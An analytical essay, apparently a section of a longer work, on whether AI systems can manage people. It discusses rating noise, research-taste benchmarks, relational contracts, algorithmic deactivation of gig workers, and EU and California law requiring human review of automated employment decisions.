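Companies usually use subjective ratings to reward work that has no score, and these ratings are very noisy. In *Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings* (2000), Scullen, Mount and Goff analysed two sets of ratings covering more than 4,000 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager, and the managers also rated themselves. The raters' individual habits accounted for 62% of the variation in one set and 53% in the other, while the managers' performance accounted for only 21% and 25%.

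So a typical rating revealed more about the rater than about the person rated. These ratings were meant to help managers develop, and raters may be more careful, or more lenient, when pay is at stake. Averaging ratings from several people helps. If everything except performance were independent between raters, performance would account for about half of the variation in the average of four ratings in the first set, but few workers have four bosses who know their work.

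Using one AI model to rate everyone would solve part of this problem, because Tom would no longer get lower ratings for having a stricter boss than Ines. But the model would still have its own biases, with no other raters to average them out. A firm that switched from many human raters to one AI rater would get more consistent ratings, and might mistake that consistency for accuracy.

Human managers can also misjudge whom to promote. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) examined sales workers at 131 firms and found that the firms tended to promote their best sellers, although strong sellers turned out to be worse managers than their other characteristics would have predicted. Experience of working with colleagues on sales was a better sign of a good manager. Human managers are supposed to look beyond scores, but here they seem to have relied on sales performance,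 which didn't measure the ability to manage.

The firms may have had a good reason to promote their best sellers. The hope of promotion makes everyone sell harder, as in Lazear and Rosen's tournament theory, and a firm that promoted the best potential managers instead would lose some of that effort. Benson and colleagues found that firms gave sales less weight when the management job carried more responsibility and when sales staff already had strong incentive pay, which suggests a deliberate trade-off rather than a mistake. Firms don't face this trade-off with AI workers, because they don't have to promote an AI system to get it to sell.

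Human judgement can be bad, but AI models still do worse on at least one task where quality can't be measured. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, where nobody can say in advance which would pay off. They counted the choice experienced researchers preferred as the right answer. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with those researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models did little better than chance.

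When researchers first scored the proposals alone, they agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A manager who decides alone in an afternoon is much closer to that figure than to 77%. Discussing the proposals in pairs and keeping only strongly held judgements raised agreement to 68%, and keeping only pairs of proposals with a clear gap in score raised it to 77%.

Fable 5's score may also understate what it could do. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that on pairs like those 18, models pay too much attention to how well a proposal answers the assigned question. A consistent error like this is probably easier to fix than a general lack of judgement.

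As with other AI judges, agreement with experts doesn't prove accuracy. Only the results of the proposed research could show who judged better, and these proposals have no results.

### Directing experiments with a score to aim at

The benchmark *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared AI models with human experts at deciding which experiments to run. It split each of eight AI research tasks between two roles. A "Researcher", either a model or a person, described experiments and drew conclusions. A "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments and wrote reports. The Researcher never saw the Coder's code.

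The Researcher's job is close to a manager's. It decides what the Coder should do next, learns about the work only through reports, and has to stop lines of work that aren't making progress. But the job is simpler than a real manager's, because the Researcher has only one worker, doesn't hire or dismiss anyone, and reads the Coder's reports only after separate AI monitors have checked them.

Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human standard. They then compared how much computing the model and the expert needed to reach the same score:

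multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it would typically need about 17 hours to get as far as the expert did in 40. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead is fairly secure but its size is uncertain. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the Coder and the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt.

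Speed has improved faster than the quality of the final result. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, while their final scores, ignoring how long the models took, have doubled about every 15 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the tasks suited the models. They chose problems that are easy to verify, with scoring that usually takes under ten minutes and contains little noise. A Researcher could try something, see the score and adjust. Most managers don't get such fast, clear feedback on a new hire or a reorganisation, and wouldn't get it on Ravi's rebuild.

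Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this mattered by hiding the score in four of the tasks. The models knew that a score existed but not how it worked, and they had no examples to test against. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both lost about half, but with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. Nobody tested Opus 5.5 this way, but a similar loss would take it from 2.3 to about 1.1, level with the best experts. Those experts could see the score, so the comparison favours them.

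I put more weight on this than on most other evidence about unmeasured work because it removes the measure without changing the task. It suggests that an AI manager gets much worse without a measure, but not that people do better, since they might lose half of their efficiency too.

The experts kept one clear advantage, which was in telling real improvements from chance. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A manager with the same habit could promote a worker because of one lucky month.

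### Promises that no court can enforce

Ravi's contract can't tie his pay to the quality of his design, because no court could tell whether the design was good. His manager can still promise him a bonus if she thinks the design is good. Economists call this a relational contract, an agreement that holds only because both sides want to keep working together. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, analysed when a firm will keep such a promise.

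Suppose the firm earns *P* a year from Ravi's job as long as he trusts it. If it breaks its word, he will never again work for a promise, and the firm will earn only *F* a year by paying him on recorded measures. With an interest rate of *r*, the firm keeps its promise of a bonus *B* if

*B* ≤ (*P* − *F*) / *r*

If *P* is $5,000, *F* is $3,500 and the interest rate is 10%, the firm can credibly promise up to $15,000, so a promise of $10,000 is safe.

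If the recorded measure improves so that the firm could earn $4,300 without Ravi's trust, the limit drops to $7,000, and he should no longer believe the promise of $10,000. Baker and colleagues show that when recorded measures are close enough to perfect, the firm can't credibly make any promise of this kind, because it would lose too little by breaking it.

Better measurement can also make promises more credible. Suppose the recorded measure is so poor that the job isn't worth having without trust, so *F* is zero, and *P* is $800. The limit is then $8,000. If a better measure raises *P* to $1,200 but is still useless alone, *F* stays at zero, the limit rises to $12,000, and the bonus becomes credible. So an AI manager that measures more of the work may weaken or strengthen its own promises, depending on how well the firm could manage without trust.

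Whether workers should believe an AI manager's promise depends largely on who controls the AI. The system has no use for the $10,000 itself, but its owner may be tempted to keep the money and can change the system's instructions overnight. A human manager also answers to an owner, but she may object, resign or tell Ravi what happened.

Managers also have to remember their promises to staff in order to keep them, and Luna lost track of its own handbook. A firm can fix this by keeping a list of promises that every later model must read. This might even be an improvement, since unwritten promises are often lost when a human manager leaves.

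Unlike a human manager, an AI manager can give a verdict that others can reproduce. Suppose a worker is due a bonus if a design is good enough. The contract could name the exact model, instructions and evidence used to judge the design, and a third party could hold the bonus and pay it if the model approves. A court could then rerun the judgement. But the worker could rerun it too, and adjust the report on the design until the model approved, without improving the design itself. To prevent this, the firm would have to keep part of the judging process secret, and the worker would again have to trust the judgement without being able to check it.

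Another solution is to fix the total payout. If the firm commits to dividing $15,000 among Ines, Tom and Ravi, they needn't worry that it will underrate them to save money, because it pays the same amount whatever their ratings. They still have to worry about favouritism, and each now gains when the others do badly.

Evidence on whether people accept AI verdicts comes mostly from platform work, where apps assign jobs and suspend workers. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. On those figures, roughly one respondent in seven had lost access to work over an accusation that didn't hold up. In interviews across a dozen countries, drivers said they accepted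 unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings.

These workers have good reason to distrust the verdicts, but that may be more because they can't get an explanation or appeal than because no human is involved. Most applicants in the Philippines chose an AI interviewer when a human would make the decision afterward. Nobody has separated the two causes by comparing workers under an AI manager that explains its decisions and hears appeals with workers under a human manager who does the same.

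### What the law requires

The fourth claim, about responsibility, depends partly on law. Most of the relevant rules protect people, so a company whose workers were all AI systems could assign and replace them without triggering those rules. For human workers, the law as of December 2026 is as follows.

| Rules | What they require | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No solely automated decision with major effects on a person, apart from some exceptions | In force |
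| EU Platform Work Directive | A human decision to suspend or dismiss, and human review of other significant decisions | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, employment rules | Human oversight of AI used to hire, assign, evaluate or dismiss | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | Notice, and often a right to opt out or appeal to a person | Existing uses must comply by 1 January 2027 |

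Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is the oldest of these and has led to the largest penalty. It allows fully automated decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under this article and the rules on informing people. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. These decisions counted as automated because there was no human intervention at all, according to the French regulator's account of the case, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board notes that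 there is no final court decision. Uber told Reuters that its policies now include human review (DutchNews.nl, 2026).

Article 22 may still change, as the EU is revising parts of the GDPR. White reported in October 2026 that national governments had settled their position and were about to negotiate with the European Parliament (*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

The Platform Work Directive is stricter but covers only people who work through digital platforms. Only a human can decide to suspend or dismiss them, and platforms must tell them how automated systems evaluate them. The staff who oversee those systems must have training and the authority to override a decision, and CMS's *From gig to guarantee* adds that the platform can't dismiss or discipline them for doing so.

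A directive takes effect mainly through national laws. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that 23 of the 27 member states missed the deadline. Haász (2026) lists the four that met it as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, a Hungarian report. A courier's protection against automated dismissal therefore still depends on the country, though Article 22 applies in all of them.

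Under the AI Act, systems are high-risk if they recruit, promote or dismiss people, monitor their performance, or assign tasks based on their behaviour. Employers will have to assign oversight of these systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell workers before using such a system. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a later regulation deferred them, for reasons given in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The oversight requirement in *Article 14* has not changed.

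California relies more on notice and appeal. Its privacy regulations cover businesses above a certain size that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, pay, work assignments and dismissal. A business must let people opt out unless they can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. For hiring, pay and work assignments, it also doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it shows that the system works as intended and doesn't discriminate. Separate civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated employment decisions and require employers to keep the relevant data for four years.

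### A person on paper and a person with judgement

These laws give a firm a reason to employ a person, but they aren't evidence that the person will make better decisions. At Andon Labs, humans reviewed Luna's recommendation before carrying out the dismissal. That review would probably satisfy most of these rules even if every reviewer had simply agreed.

Lawmakers have tried to prevent people from rubber-stamping automated decisions. Under California's regulations, a decision counts as human only if the person knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The EU's rules on training and authority have a similar purpose. These rules make it possible for a reviewer to disagree with the system, but she still needs skill to disagree in the right cases.

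Suppose an AI manager recommends 1,000 dismissals, of which 950 are justified and 50 are not. A reviewer who approves all of them prevents no injustice. One who overturns 10% at random saves about 5 workers from wrongful dismissal but also keeps about 95 whom the firm had good reason to dismiss. That is worthwhile only if a wrongful dismissal does more than 19 times as much harm as keeping a bad worker. A reviewer who talks to each worker and overturns 40 of the wrong decisions and 20 of the right ones is worth having under almost any weighting of those two harms.

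The firm can find out which kind of reviewer it has by planting cases with known answers, as it would with any other checker. Careful review needn't be expensive. At two hours a case and $50 an hour, reviewing 10,000 suspensions would cost $1 million, about a thousandth of Uber's fine.

A company can also be held responsible without a human manager. The Dutch authority fined two Uber companies, and no individual manager had to pay. A company with no human staff could be held responsible in the same way, since it could own assets, carry insurance and lose a lawsuit. But it would need enough money to cover the harm it caused, or a fine would do little to deter it.

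An AI-run company can't supply a manager with a personal stake in a decision. A human manager who unfairly dismisses a worker may lose her job or her colleagues' respect, and may have to explain herself to the worker. But the directive deliberately removes part of that pressure by protecting reviewers from punishment for overriding the system. This makes sense if the main danger is that reviewers will agree with the system too easily, because then their independence from the employer is more useful than their fear of it.
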